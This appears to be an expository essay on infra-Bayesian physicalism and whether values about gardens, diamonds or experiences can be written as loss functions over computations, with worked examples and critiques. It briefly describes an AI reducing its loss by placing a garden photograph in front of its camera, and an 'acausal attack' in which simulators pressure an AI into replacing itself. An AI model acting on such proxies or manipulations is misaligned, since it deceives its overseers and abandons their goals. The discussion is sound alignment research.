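# Whether human values about the physical world can be expressed as preferences over computations

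## The question and the terms it needs

Much of what people value seems to lie in the physical world, such as a house, a friend, or a forest that nobody visits. Some researchers in the foundations of artificial intelligence nevertheless hold that an agent's values should be expressed as preferences about which computations the universe performs. The leading formal version of this view is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel published in 2021. If this view is right, one can restate a person's wish for a house as a wish that certain programs run, without leaving anything out. Whether one can do so is partly an old dispute in the philosophy of value. It also matters in practice, because anyone who builds an AI to act on human wishes has to write those wishes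 down in some terms.

### Three gardens

A person wants a garden and can choose among three worlds that would give them the same experience. The physical garden has soil, roots and roses. The simulated garden is a computer program that calculates the growth of every plant, above ground and below, and sends the resulting sights and smells to the person's senses. The painted garden is a set of pictures and scents that an artist prepared in advance, with no plants growing in soil or in a computer.

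Someone who wants only the experience of a garden has no reason to prefer one of these worlds to another. Someone else may care that seeds germinate unseen and ivy slowly covers the fence, without minding whether this happens in earth or in a machine. That person will accept the physical garden or the simulated one but reject the painted one. Many people, if asked, would say they meant real plants, which only the physical garden has.

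A loss function expresses such preferences by assigning each outcome a number, where lower is better. An agent with a loss function picks the action with the lowest expected loss. (A utility function is the same with the sign reversed.) In the table below, a loss of 0 means that a world contains what the person values, and 1 means that it does not.

| What the loss depends on | Physical garden | Simulated garden | Painted garden |
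|---|---|---|---|
| The person's experiences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The computations that run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The physical things that exist | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern arises because a function gives one output for each input. Two worlds that agree in everything the loss function takes as input therefore receive the same number, however much they differ otherwise. A function's domain is the set of its possible inputs. If the domain is experiences, no choice of numbers will make the painted garden come out worse than the physical one. Likewise, if the physical and the simulated garden run the same computations, a loss function over computations cannot rank one above the other.

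The painted garden is best understood as a limited deception, good enough to fool a person who never digs where the artist has prepared nothing. If the person could dig anywhere, for years, a machine could show the right picture after every spadeful only by working out what the roots were doing. It would then be computing at least part of the garden's growth.

### What it means for the world to run a computation

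An algorithm is a procedure that anyone can follow step by step without ingenuity, such as long multiplication. A program is an algorithm written out exactly, and a computation is a program together with its input, such as long multiplication applied to 7 and 9. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives examples on very different scales. One is calculating 7×9. Another is finding what colour one square will be a million steps after a given starting position in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. A third is working out how an exact description of all of someone's neurons would respond to an exact description of what reaches their senses.

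The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that the same abstract description can fit silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers. Two quite different physical processes can therefore perform the same computation. A simulation is a process that runs a program whose successive states match those of another process, real or imagined, down to a chosen level of detail.

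It is harder to say what a physical object must do to count as running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just like a simple circuit that flips its own output at each step. If running a program requires only a matching set of labels, the rock is running this one. Several philosophers avoid this result by also requiring the object to behave as the program would under other conditions. The same rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool, whereas the circuit would flip at any hour. Others restrict the labelling in different ways, and the question remains open. In *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical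 Signature of Computation*, a review of one recent attempt to distinguish physical systems that compute from those that don't, Kersten (2026) grants that laptops and brains seem to compute while rocks and buckets of water do not, but finds this harder to justify than one might expect.

The garden case shows why the line matters to the theory of value. Under a very loose standard, the hardware that displays the painted garden also computes a garden's growth under some labelling, so all three worlds score alike. A very strict standard causes a different problem. Scientists can model rivers and ecosystems on a computer, but the encyclopedia's entry on physical computation notes that this does not mean a river computes anything. If the physical garden computes nothing either, a person who valued the computation of a garden's growth would have to prefer the simulation to the real garden, which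 is surely not what anyone intended.

Kosoy's standard falls between these two. She explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, one uses a theory of the physical world to work out what the world would look like if the output is 0, and then if it is 1. If the two worlds look alike, there is no reason to say that the universe runs the program. If they have nothing in common, the universe runs it. If the theory gives two ranges of possible worlds that partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs.

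Kosoy's own example is an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The program is the agent's decision procedure, the input is the sight of the red room, and the output determines which arm the agent lifts. If a theory of physics predicts one world when the output is "left" and a different world when it is "right", the theory implies that somewhere the agent is looking at a red room. Kosoy imagines the program itself giving a different output, whereas the philosophers who discuss the rock imagine the rock in a different physical state.

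The standard is broad. Ogren, who writes "instantiated" where Kosoy and Appel write "realized" or "manifest", says the universe would never have run 7×9 only if nobody had ever typed it into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The grid counts even though it involves no computer. By the same reasoning, a physical garden runs the program of its own growth, because if the program gave a different height for a rose in June, the flower bed would be different. The simulated garden runs the program for the same reason. The painted garden doesn't, because the artist never consulted the program and the pictures would look the same whatever its output. The middle row of the table therefore holds, but it relies on a wider notion of computing than many philosophers accept.

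### Why the designer of an AI has to choose a domain

The classical theory of learning agents describes an agent by its observations and actions, and defines reward or loss as a function of them. Under this theory, an AI that tends a garden, and whose loss depends only on its camera, could minimize that loss by putting a good photograph of a garden in front of the lens. Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that human values can't necessarily be expressed in terms of human inputs and outputs. In the later interview with Filan, she gave two examples. She cares about a person's suffering whether or not she sees the person, and the goal of a paperclip maximizer (a stock example of an AI that aims only to produce paperclips) is for paperclips to exist even when it isn't looking at them.

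Defining rewards over observations also causes difficulty when there are two agents. Each has its own observations, so their rewards are functions on different domains, and it is awkward even to state that an AI and a human want the same thing. Ogren makes this point but grants that researchers have made substantial progress on unobserved rewards within the classical framework. The objection to using observations as the domain is therefore that it is awkward and risky, which does not show that the classical approach is beyond repair.

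One advantage of observations is that the list of signals an agent's sensors can deliver stays the same even if the agent revises its whole theory of the world. AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's idealized universal agent, relies on this and maximizes the values in its reward channel. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this approach unsatisfactory. He argues that the builders of an AI care about changes in its environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may seek to manipulate.

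The natural alternative is to define the loss on physical states, but this can cause an ontological crisis, the problem that gave de Blanc's paper its title. An ontology here is the inventory of things and states in an agent's model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal, stated in the old terms, may have no definite meaning in the new ones. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them. The paperclip maximizer has the same problem when it learns quantum field theory, because its best model of the universe now describes the states of fields and does not include paperclips. Until someone translates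 its goal into the new terms, it cannot rank field configurations.

De Blanc offered one way to find a translation. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old ontology, O₁ the set in the new one, and U the designer's utility function on O₀. If φ maps each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states, then applying φ and then U gives a utility function on O₁. He chose φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model would reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, and then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the ends of the long corridor to the ends of the short one and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells. The agent still wanted to be at the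 right-hand end, as most people would expect.

Handling a fifth cell in a corridor is much easier than identifying a paperclip in quantum field theory. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it becomes intractable for large ontologies. He notes that humans also face ontological crises and suggests finding out how they cope. This is a fair point, since people kept wanting chairs after physicists revised their account of what chairs are made of. Kosoy and Appel instead define preferences over computations, reasoning that a program remains the same program whichever physics turns out to be true.

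### Computationalism about value and computationalism about the mind

The word "computationalism" usually refers to a claim about minds. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) states it as the claim that the mind is a computing system, which its defenders mean literally. Computationalism about value is the claim that value belongs to the computations that run and not to their physical makeup. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy accepts a consequence of this view, which is that for an agent of the kind she describes, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it.

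A person can easily accept the claim about minds without accepting the claim about value. If thoughts and feelings are computations, an exact simulation of a person would think and feel too. This implies nothing about roses, which have no thoughts. The encyclopedia's entry on the computational theory of mind reports an old objection to machine thought, that a computer simulation of the weather does not really rain. Someone who believes that minds are computations can reply that simulated thinking is real thinking, yet agree that simulated rain is not real rain. Such a person may regard simulated friends as friends and still want a physical garden with wet soil.

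The reverse combination is also consistent. Someone may believe that consciousness requires living tissue and yet care only about which programs run, such as whether a certain proof gets worked out or a certain pattern in the Game of Life unfolds. But if that person also cares about conscious experience as such, the position becomes inconsistent. On their own theory of mind, a brain and a chip could run the same program while only the brain was conscious, and a loss function over computations would have to assign both the same loss. Most people who want to state ordinary human values as preferences over computations will therefore need some computationalism about the mind too. With it, they can even recover the first row of the table, by making the loss depend only on the program that is the person and the inputs it receives. Ogren attaches a still stronger doctrine to infra-Bayesian physicalism,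 that whether something exists is a matter of whether a computation is instantiated, but the claim about value does not require it.

### The rival views and where they part

There are four competing views about the garden. Computationalism about value holds that the simulated garden is fully as good as the physical one. A second view holds that contact with the actual world matters in itself. Many readers know this view from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experiences desired while the body floats in a tank. Virtual realists hold that things inside a simulation are real, so a simulated rose is a real object, though perhaps of a different kind from a botanical rose. The fourth view keeps values in physical or everyday terms, as wishes about plants and people, which have to be translated whenever physical theory changes.

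These views largely agree about the painted garden, since all of them allow for wanting more than pictures. They disagree about whether an original is worth more than a perfect simulation of it, and about provenance, the causal history that makes one canvas a Vermeer and its exact duplicate a copy. Objects that nobody will ever observe raise a different difficulty, because each view has to explain what makes it true that such an object exists. Things that people want not to exist, such as suffering, are also difficult, because the 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism does not allow an agent to prefer that a program not run.

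## The case for placing value in computations

Kosoy and Appel start from an agent that does not yet know which theory of physics is true, so it gives some weight to each of many theories. One may describe the world as particles in positions and another as quantum fields, and each has its own set of possible physical states, which they write as Φ. To choose an action, the agent has to weigh its losses under one theory against its losses under the others, so it needs a loss function that makes sense under all of them. The domain of that function cannot be any single theory's Φ, since the agent would face an ontological crisis as soon as it considered another theory.

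One repair is to choose a fixed list of valued things, such as paperclips or gardens, and require every theory to come with a map from its states to that list. De Blanc's φ, which matched a five-cell corridor to a four-cell one, is a map of this kind. Kosoy and Appel regard any such map as a bridge rule, an added rule that translates a physical theory into an agent's observations or into the things it values. They think bridge rules seriously damage an agent's reasoning, and most of their case against physical domains depends on this claim.

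### What bridge rules do to an agent

The problem is easiest to see with observations. The equations of physics describe fields or particles, not what a given camera will record. If an AI's hypotheses are predictions of its own inputs, as AIXI's are, each hypothesis must also specify where the camera is and how the surrounding physics becomes pixel values. Kosoy and Appel suspect that this takes more information to specify than the laws of physics do. The extra length matters because these agents use a simplicity prior, which gives hypotheses with longer descriptions a lower initial probability, typically halving it for every extra bit.

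Kosoy pointed out to Filan that if someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black, the AI may take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) then changes. "All pixels black" is a short phrase in the AI's own vocabulary, so this hypothesis is barely longer than the one in which physics stays the same, and it gets nearly as much probability. A physicist would dismiss the idea at once, because one particular camera under one particular towel takes a very long description in the vocabulary of physics.

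A stranger problem is what Kosoy and Appel call an acausal attack, in which beings with no physical connection to an agent influence what it does. Kosoy credits the underlying idea to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and admits that it sounds absurd at first. Intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate everything our AI will observe and write the result into something like electron spins, which are easy to specify in terms of their physics. Our AI would then have two explanations for what it sees. It may live in an ordinary universe, with a long rule for locating its camera, or in the simulators' universe, with a short rule for reading the spins. If the second description is 100 bits shorter, the AI favours it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The simulators can then make their simulation depart from our reality at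 a moment they choose, so that something wonderful happens in it if the AI replaces itself with a program they prefer, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself before it can see that the prediction was false.

Kosoy and Appel give two replies to the objection that a few thousand extra bits matter little. The objection is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that uses a simplicity prior and needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to predict as well as any thousand-bit rule. First, practical learners can do far worse. In a game where an agent earns a reward only by entering the right n-digit password, the time it needs grows exponentially with n, though the password's description grows only in proportion to n. Second, wrong predictions can be rare but important. The second reply seems weightier, since it applies even to an ideal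 learner that makes few mistakes, if one of them is irreversible.

The same problems arise when a hypothesis maps physics to valued things instead of observations. Once a hypothesis contains a translation from physics to paperclips, it takes little extra complexity to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. Simulators could also use the same attack, encoding a picture of our world's paperclips in the microscopic state of their own universe so that the map from their physics to paperclips is much shorter than the map from ours. An agent with a simplicity prior might then conclude that the paperclips it cares about are patterns of electron spins in the simulators' universe.

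Kosoy and Appel conclude that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize, since no physical theory owns the list of programs.

This argument by elimination leaves a gap. It counts against letting each hypothesis supply its own map, because a hypothesis could then gain probability by supplying a conveniently short one. It has less force against a map that the agent works out from each hypothesis by one fixed method, which is roughly what de Blanc attempted. Kosoy and Appel's own proposal also uses a fixed method, in which the same operation determines, for every hypothesis, which programs the world runs.

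### From physics to programs

The theory begins with a finite list of programs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has the four members 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that has not run the programs may not know which. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but each computational universe assigns them one anyway. Kosoy considers this harmless because no observation could ever contradict the assigned output.

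The manifest facts are the facts about program outputs that the physical world fixes or encodes. Kosoy and Appel represent them by α, the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical world leaves open. If α is {10, 11}, the world fixes the first output at 1 and leaves the second open, so it runs the first program but shows no sign of running the second. If α is {10}, it runs both. If α contains all four members of Γ, the world fixes nothing about either program. In an intermediate case, such as when α is {00, 11}, the world fixes that the two outputs agree but not what they are.

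The loss function takes a pair (y, α), where y is the true computational universe and a member of α. The loss therefore depends on which programs run and what they output. Physical states do not appear in it.

Physical states do appear in the agent's beliefs. A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about what programs output (Γ) and what the physical world is like (Φ). Someone who starts a long calculation on a laptop knows neither the answer nor the digits that will appear on the screen, but expects the two to match. The agent uses links like this to infer which programs are running.

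Θ is a set of probability distributions, which lets the theory represent Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty with no single probability attached. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is lowest. The theory needs a set because the test for whether a program runs involves supposing that its output is different. If the agent gave outputs 0 and 1 a fixed probability of one half each, supposing a different output would change those probabilities, and the program would count as running whatever the world was like. Kosoy has said that with ordinary probabilities the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes.

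The bridge transform turns Θ into beliefs about manifest facts. Its output is a set of beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where x is the physical state. A candidate belief is tested by applying a rule that changes the outputs of programs, then discarding the cases in which the new outputs contradict the manifest facts. The candidate belongs to the set if and only if, for every such rule, what remains is still a belief that Θ allows. The idea is that if the physical world leaves an output open, the output can change without changing anything physical. This condition makes precise Kosoy's informal test, that the world runs a program if the world would look different were the program's output different.

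### A worked example

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a theory of physics links the program to a lamp that ends up red or blue.

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is blue |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½(|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6, the highest probability the bridge transform allows for the program not running is one minus this distance, which is 0.3.

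The 0.3 follows from the definition. In a candidate belief where the output is 0, the lamp is blue with probability 0.1, so the cases where the program is not running and the lamp is blue have a total probability of at most 0.1. Changing the output to 1 removes the cases where the program is running, because the new output contradicts a manifest fact. The cases where it is not running remain, and they must fit the theory's prediction for output 1, under which the lamp is red with probability 0.2. The red cases therefore have a total probability of at most 0.2, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3.

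Suppose a hidden switch connects the lamp to the program with probability 0.7. When connected, the lamp turns red for output 0 and blue for output 1. Otherwise, its color doesn't depend on the program, and it is red with probability 2/3. The probability of red is then 0.7 + (0.3 × 2/3) = 0.9 for output 0 and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for output 1, as in the table.

The 0.3 is only an upper limit on the probability that the program is not running. The true probability could be zero, because a closer look at the lamp or its surroundings might reveal some small feature that depends on the output. In the 2021 theory, an agent can never be certain that a program is not running, which is why there is a restriction on what such an agent can want.

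### How the physical theories drop out

The agent applies the bridge transform to each theory separately, using that theory's own Φ. It then discards the physical states and finally takes a weighted average over the theories. The order matters. Suppose the lamp is red exactly when the output is 0 under one theory, and exactly when the output is 1 under another. Both theories imply that the program runs. If the agent averaged them first with equal weights, the lamp would have an even chance of being red whatever the output, and the agent would lose the evidence that the program runs.

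Kosoy and Appel also prove results about describing the same world in finer detail, for instance in atoms instead of everyday objects. A finer description can reveal additional manifest facts. But if one can fill in the finer details from the coarse description without consulting any further programs, the manifest facts stay the same. This partly makes precise the hope that values over computations will survive a change of physics.

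A reader of the original article asked what Φ contributes, given that it disappears before the agent computes its loss. Kosoy answered that Φ matters for the agent's prior, which should arguably favour a simple theory of physics, though it may be possible to reformulate her theory without Φ. She added that her theory deals with the problem of ontology by asserting that the correct ontology consists of program outputs and manifest facts. The theorems show that this domain behaves well, but the choice of domain still rests on the argument about bridge rules.

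### Whether the test depends on who applies it

A critic might suspect that this theory has only moved the bridge rule into Θ, because Θ still has to include a connection between the program of a garden's growth and a particular patch of quantum fields. Filan asked Kosoy how much work an agent has to do to specify this connection. She replied that the agent can start from a prior that allows any connection or none, and then use evidence to narrow the possibilities.

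The translation problem therefore remains, but as a question of fact. This is an improvement if the agent can check the facts. An agent can run a program that models a rose, compare its output with a rose, and learn something about whether the two are linked. De Blanc's agent could not use such an experiment to learn whether the middle of the long corridor is worth as much as the middle of the short one. If a program were too large to run, or a garden too far away to visit, the agent would have to rely more on its prior.

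The warming rock example raised the worry that what a system computes depends on how an observer labels its states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) illustrates this with a two-input logic gate. If +5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false", the gate computes AND. With the labels swapped, the same gate computes OR, though nothing physical has changed. The paper concludes that computational structure cannot ground consciousness, because that structure is always relative to an observer.

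Defenders of objective computation have answers, but each depends on a prior choice. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that, once we choose how to divide up a circuit and which interventions on it to consider, its voltage changes are physical events that no relabelling alters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes that a system implements a computation when the computation's causal model is an abstraction of a translated model of the system. The paper acknowledges that which computations a system implements then depends on which translations we allow.

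The gate should not be much of a problem for Kosoy and Appel. With the labels swapped, the output of OR is always the opposite of the output of AND, so whenever the world determines one, it also determines the other for anyone who knows this rule of logic. An agent can therefore count both programs as running. The rock is a harder case, because the bridge transform can't be used to decide whether the rock is running a program until the agent has a belief about how the two are linked. For most rocks and most programs, a hypothesis linking them would probably be long and contrived, so a simplicity prior would give it little weight. But the answer then depends on a prior that Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined for their setting.

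Kosoy and Appel raise a related doubt. If a hypothesis implies some fact about a program's output, the bridge transform always counts that fact as manifest. But a hypothesis is one agent's belief, so which programs run would seem to depend on the believer. They tentatively reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the fact, the world encodes that fact in the agent, and a second agent who knows that the first has learned it must agree. They list a proper proof of such agreement among their open problems. Agreement matters if an AI and its user are supposed to hold the same values, because a shared loss function is little help if they disagree about which programs are running.

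### What the view is supposed to gain

One claimed advantage is that all agents' loss functions share a domain, which makes it easier to compare agents with different sensors. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the resulting definition trivial: two agents have the same values if they have the same loss function. Kosoy and Appel expect this to make it easier to transfer a loss function from a user to an AI whose sensors and motors are nothing like a human's. However, a selfish agent's loss function refers to the agent's own source code. An AI that copied the formula "my own happiness" from its user would pursue its own happiness, so it has to copy the version that names the user.

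Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the shared domain could also help get an AI to report honestly what it knows. If the AI's idea of truth concerns only its own inputs, it is unclear what an honest answer to a human would be. But an AI and a human can both talk about which programs run and what they output. Aumann's agreement theorem holds that rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Kosoy conjectured a version in which agents that do not privilege their own viewpoint would reach the same conclusions about the universe they share. If so, an AI could not decide that it was in a hostile simulation while its user, looking at the same world, had no reason to think so.

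Kosoy has since built on the theory in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview of her research. It describes Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothesized method for getting an AI to learn its user's values and act on them. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, still lists the method as one candidate approach.

Another advantage is that the agent can care about things nobody observes. This requires no addition to the theory, because the loss function does not take observations as input.

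The third is indifference to what the world is ultimately made of. Kosoy asked why it should affect her liking for trees and happy people whether the universe consists of quarks, strings or something else. Most people would agree with her, and anyone who does has some reason to want a loss function that ignores the substrate. But such a loss function makes the indifference compulsory. Filan imagined someone who would want chairs in a classical universe and sofas in a quantum one, because sofas suit quantum mechanics better. Kosoy answered that the kind of agent she describes cannot, in a sense, have that preference. Losing it is easy to accept because it is a silly preference. But under the same rule, the agent also cannot prefer a thing to its simulation, and many people will find that preference much harder to give up.

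Ogren lists further benefits. An agent can treat its own hardware as part of the universe, and can count a theory's ability to explain the agent's existence as evidence for that theory. The view also addresses "mindcrime", the worry that an AI might create suffering people by imagining them in enough detail. On this view, a computation matters equally whether it runs in a human brain or in the AI's own deliberations, so the AI has a reason not to simulate torture to find out what it is like. Ogren argues that a theory built to solve one problem would be unlikely to solve so many others by accident, and takes this as evidence that it has found something deep. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it would be if the problems were unrelated. Several of them come from giving the agent a privileged place in its own picture of the world, so any theory that removed this privilege might help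 with all of those.

### A sceptic who grants the mathematics

In an online discussion with Kosoy, one sceptic accepted nearly all of this as formalism. He called infra-Bayesian physicalism a "plausible guess" and agreed that it gives consistent answers to hard questions. But he was not persuaded, because he could not see how to get to it from his own intuitions about when a physical process reflects a procedure. He asked whether a person starts running a different algorithm after a few drinks, and whether a simulation matters more if it runs on a computer with wires that are twice as thick.

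In Kosoy's theory, thicker wires change nothing, because the world either runs a program on a given input or it doesn't, possibly with some probability in between. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies of a computation is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is far less clear how to count one machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

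The sceptic said that an answer like this would not be enough. He compared it to explaining the right theory of ethics to someone who believes that nothing matters unless morality is objectively compelling. The person may find the theory consistent, but nihilists and religious believers also offer consistent theories. The person instead needs help to analyse their original intuition and see where it went wrong. Without such an analysis, he thought, accepting infra-Bayesian physicalism would mean believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state, and he saw no reason to believe this.

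Kosoy replied that she was not the person to write such an explanation, and that she judges philosophical claims differently. She asks whether one can build an elegant, coherent mathematical theory around a claim, whether the theory meets reasonable requirements, and whether it fits with other well-supported theories. If the theory fails a compelling requirement, she asks whether one can prove that no theory could meet that requirement. She agreed that explaining people's intuitions is useful evidence, but thought it noisy because it depends on messy details of psychology that differ from person to person.

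Kosoy and Appel have a better defence against the charge of adding extra entities to the universe than Kosoy gave in that exchange. Anyone who uses a calculator is uncertain about what a program will output, and one can read Γ as a list of the possibilities that uncertainty leaves open, rather than as a second layer of reality. The broader complaint is harder to answer when the subject is human values. A theory of physics can succeed without matching anyone's intuitions, but the claim that someone's wish for a garden is really a wish for certain programs to run is partly a claim about that person, and what the person thinks on reflection is some of the best evidence about it.

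The theory is also unfinished by Kosoy's own standards. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025, identifies the lack of a connection to learning theory as the largest remaining gap. The argument against bridge rules was largely that they make an agent learn slowly and badly. Ogren still lists as future work defining what it would mean for agents with values over computations to learn well, and proving that they do.

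## How to write a wish for diamonds or a garden as a loss function

An agent that has worked out which programs the world runs still needs to know which of them matter, and how much. Kosoy and Appel (2021) give four recipes for this. One is for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, and the other three are for agents that care about hidden states, patterns in a cellular automaton, or diamonds.

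Each recipe starts from an ordinary loss function on histories, such as "1 if the garden ends up dead, 0 if it doesn't". It converts this into a loss function on pairs (y, α), where y is the true assignment of outputs to programs and α is the set of assignments that the physical world leaves open. The conversion requires picking a program, deciding when a history involving that program counts as real, and reducing the losses of all the real histories to a single number.

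### An agent that cares about its own experiences

An agent's source code is a program that takes the record of everything the agent has done and seen and returns its next action, so the agent's experiences are inputs to this program. Kosoy told Filan that a selfish agent would want the universe to run its source code on an input that describes taking a nice bath and eating tasty food.

A record counts as real if the world fixes what the source code does with it and with every earlier part of it, and if the record lists the actions the code actually chooses. In terms of α, the first condition means that all the assignments the world leaves open must give the same action in each case. If the agent has a computer, the record also can't contain wrong answers from it. These conditions exclude a simulation that starts the agent halfway through life with invented memories, if nothing ever ran the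 code on the earlier stages.

The loss is then

L_phys(y, α) = min over real records h of ( max over complete records d that continue h of L(d) ),

where L is the ordinary loss and a complete record is one that reaches a fixed horizon. For each real record, one looks at every way it could continue to the horizon and takes the worst. The loss is the lowest of these worst cases. So the best real history sets the loss, and the rule assumes that anything the world does not compute goes as badly as possible.

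For example, an agent might live for two evenings, take either a warm bath or a cold shower on each, and have an ordinary loss equal to the number of cold showers. If the world runs it through two baths, the loss is 0. If the world runs it through one bath and then stops, the second evening could have been either, so the rule counts it as a cold shower and the loss is 1. If the world runs one copy through two baths and another through two cold showers, the loss is 0, because the rule counts only the copy with the lower loss.

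Taking the lowest number makes the loss satisfy the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. Running more of the program can add real records but can't remove any, and adding to a list never raises its minimum. The drawback is that such an agent can never prefer dying to living on.

Assuming the worst keeps the rule from partly ignoring a bad second evening. Suppose the rule assumed an average second evening instead, and the agent had a bath and then a cold shower. Its ordinary loss is 1. But the first evening is also a real record, and on its own it would score ½, so the rule would give a loss of ½. Under the actual rule, the first evening on its own scores 1, and the loss is 1, as it should be.

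Kosoy and Appel check their rule against the classical theory of agents. If there is exactly one copy of the agent and it survives to the horizon, the new loss equals the ordinary one. They also prove that in a classical environment, where the agent's code runs only on records that really occur, every policy gets the same expected loss as before. The two losses can differ if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent in situations that never arise outside the simulation. A selfish agent then has to count the simulated experiences as its own.

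### States that nobody observes

Most people who want a garden want a real one, not just the experience of having one. To let the loss depend on hidden states, Kosoy and Appel add a transition program, T. It takes the present state, the agent's action and "nature's action", which can stand for anything else that affects the result, such as the weather, and returns the next state. A separate rule determines what the agent would observe in each state.

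A history now counts as real if the world runs the agent's code throughout, the observations match the states, and the world determines the output of T at every step. As before, the best real history sets the loss.

Kosoy and Appel note that T is part of the definition of a state, not a claim about physical reality. The recipe is therefore supposed to keep working when physical theories change. If physicists replaced quantum fields with something else, the agent would have to revise its beliefs about where T is running, but it could leave T unchanged.

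In this first version, a history stops being real when the agent's code stops running, and the rule uses the worst case from then on. Someone who plants an oak for their grandchildren would get the same loss whether the oak flourished after their death or fell the next day. Kosoy and Appel also mention a version in which the agent is not an explicit part of the states, and T takes only the present state and nature's action. The agent can still influence what happens because its choices are linked to the inputs on which the world runs T. If it decides to water the garden, the world runs T on a watered garden. This version seems closer to what a gardener wants.

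### A garden with two steps

A simple example is a garden whose state is either blooming or dead. T gives the next state from the present state and whether anyone waters the garden. The garden starts out blooming, and the horizon is two steps away. The loss is 0 if the garden is blooming at the end and 1 if it is dead. Suppose T's true output is "blooming" when a blooming garden is watered and "dead" otherwise. T has four possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so Γ, the set of all assignments, has 2⁴ = 16 members.

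This T's output is obvious, but for the calculation we have to treat T as a program whose output we don't know in advance. If the agent's hypothesis already implied the output, the bridge transform would count it as manifest in every world, and the painted garden would score as well as the others. T therefore stands in for something like a detailed growth model, whose result nobody can know without running it or growing the plants.

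In the physical garden, someone waters the plants at both steps. If T gave a different output for a blooming, watered garden, the flower bed would look different, so the physical facts determine that output. The 8 assignments in which it is "blooming" remain possible. They all give the same output at both steps, so the history "blooming, blooming, blooming" is real. This history reaches the horizon, so no steps remain that need a worst-case assumption, and the loss is 0.

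A computer that runs T on the same inputs fixes the same output and leaves the same 8 assignments open, so its loss is also 0.

The painted garden doesn't depend on any of T's outputs, so all 16 assignments remain possible. In half of them a blooming, watered garden goes on blooming, and in the other half it dies, so even the first step isn't real. Only the starting state counts as real, because no program has to produce it. The worst continuation ends with a dead garden, and the loss is 1.

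| World | Outputs of T that the world fixes | Best real history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical garden, watered twice | blooming and watered → blooming | blooming, blooming, blooming | 0 |
| Computer running T on the same inputs | blooming and watered → blooming | blooming, blooming, blooming | 0 |
| Pictures painted without evaluating T | none | blooming at the start only | 1 |
| Physical garden, never watered | blooming and dry → dead; dead and dry → dead | blooming, dead, dead | 1 |
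| One watered garden and one neglected garden | all three of the above | blooming, blooming, blooming | 0 |

The last two rows show that, under the best-history rule, a neglected garden is no worse than no garden, and it adds nothing to the loss if another garden somewhere is doing well.

These losses are for finished outcomes. An agent that is still deciding what to do can't rule out that something behind the pictures is running T, but it plans for the worst case, in which nothing is running T.

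In this example, both steps give T the same input, so the world settles both by fixing a single output. If a bulldozer flattened the physical garden after the first step, the output needed for the second step would already be manifest. The loss would still be 0, because it depends on which outputs the world fixes, regardless of how often or for how long it fixes them. Making the garden's age part of its state avoids this problem. T then gets a new input at the second step, the bulldozed garden never settles the output for it, and the worst continuation gives a loss of 1. The problem may be rare in practice, since a realistic model of a garden would hardly ever return to exactly the same state.

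### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is the best-known cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all follow one fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Kosoy and Appel ask how to write a loss function for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible.

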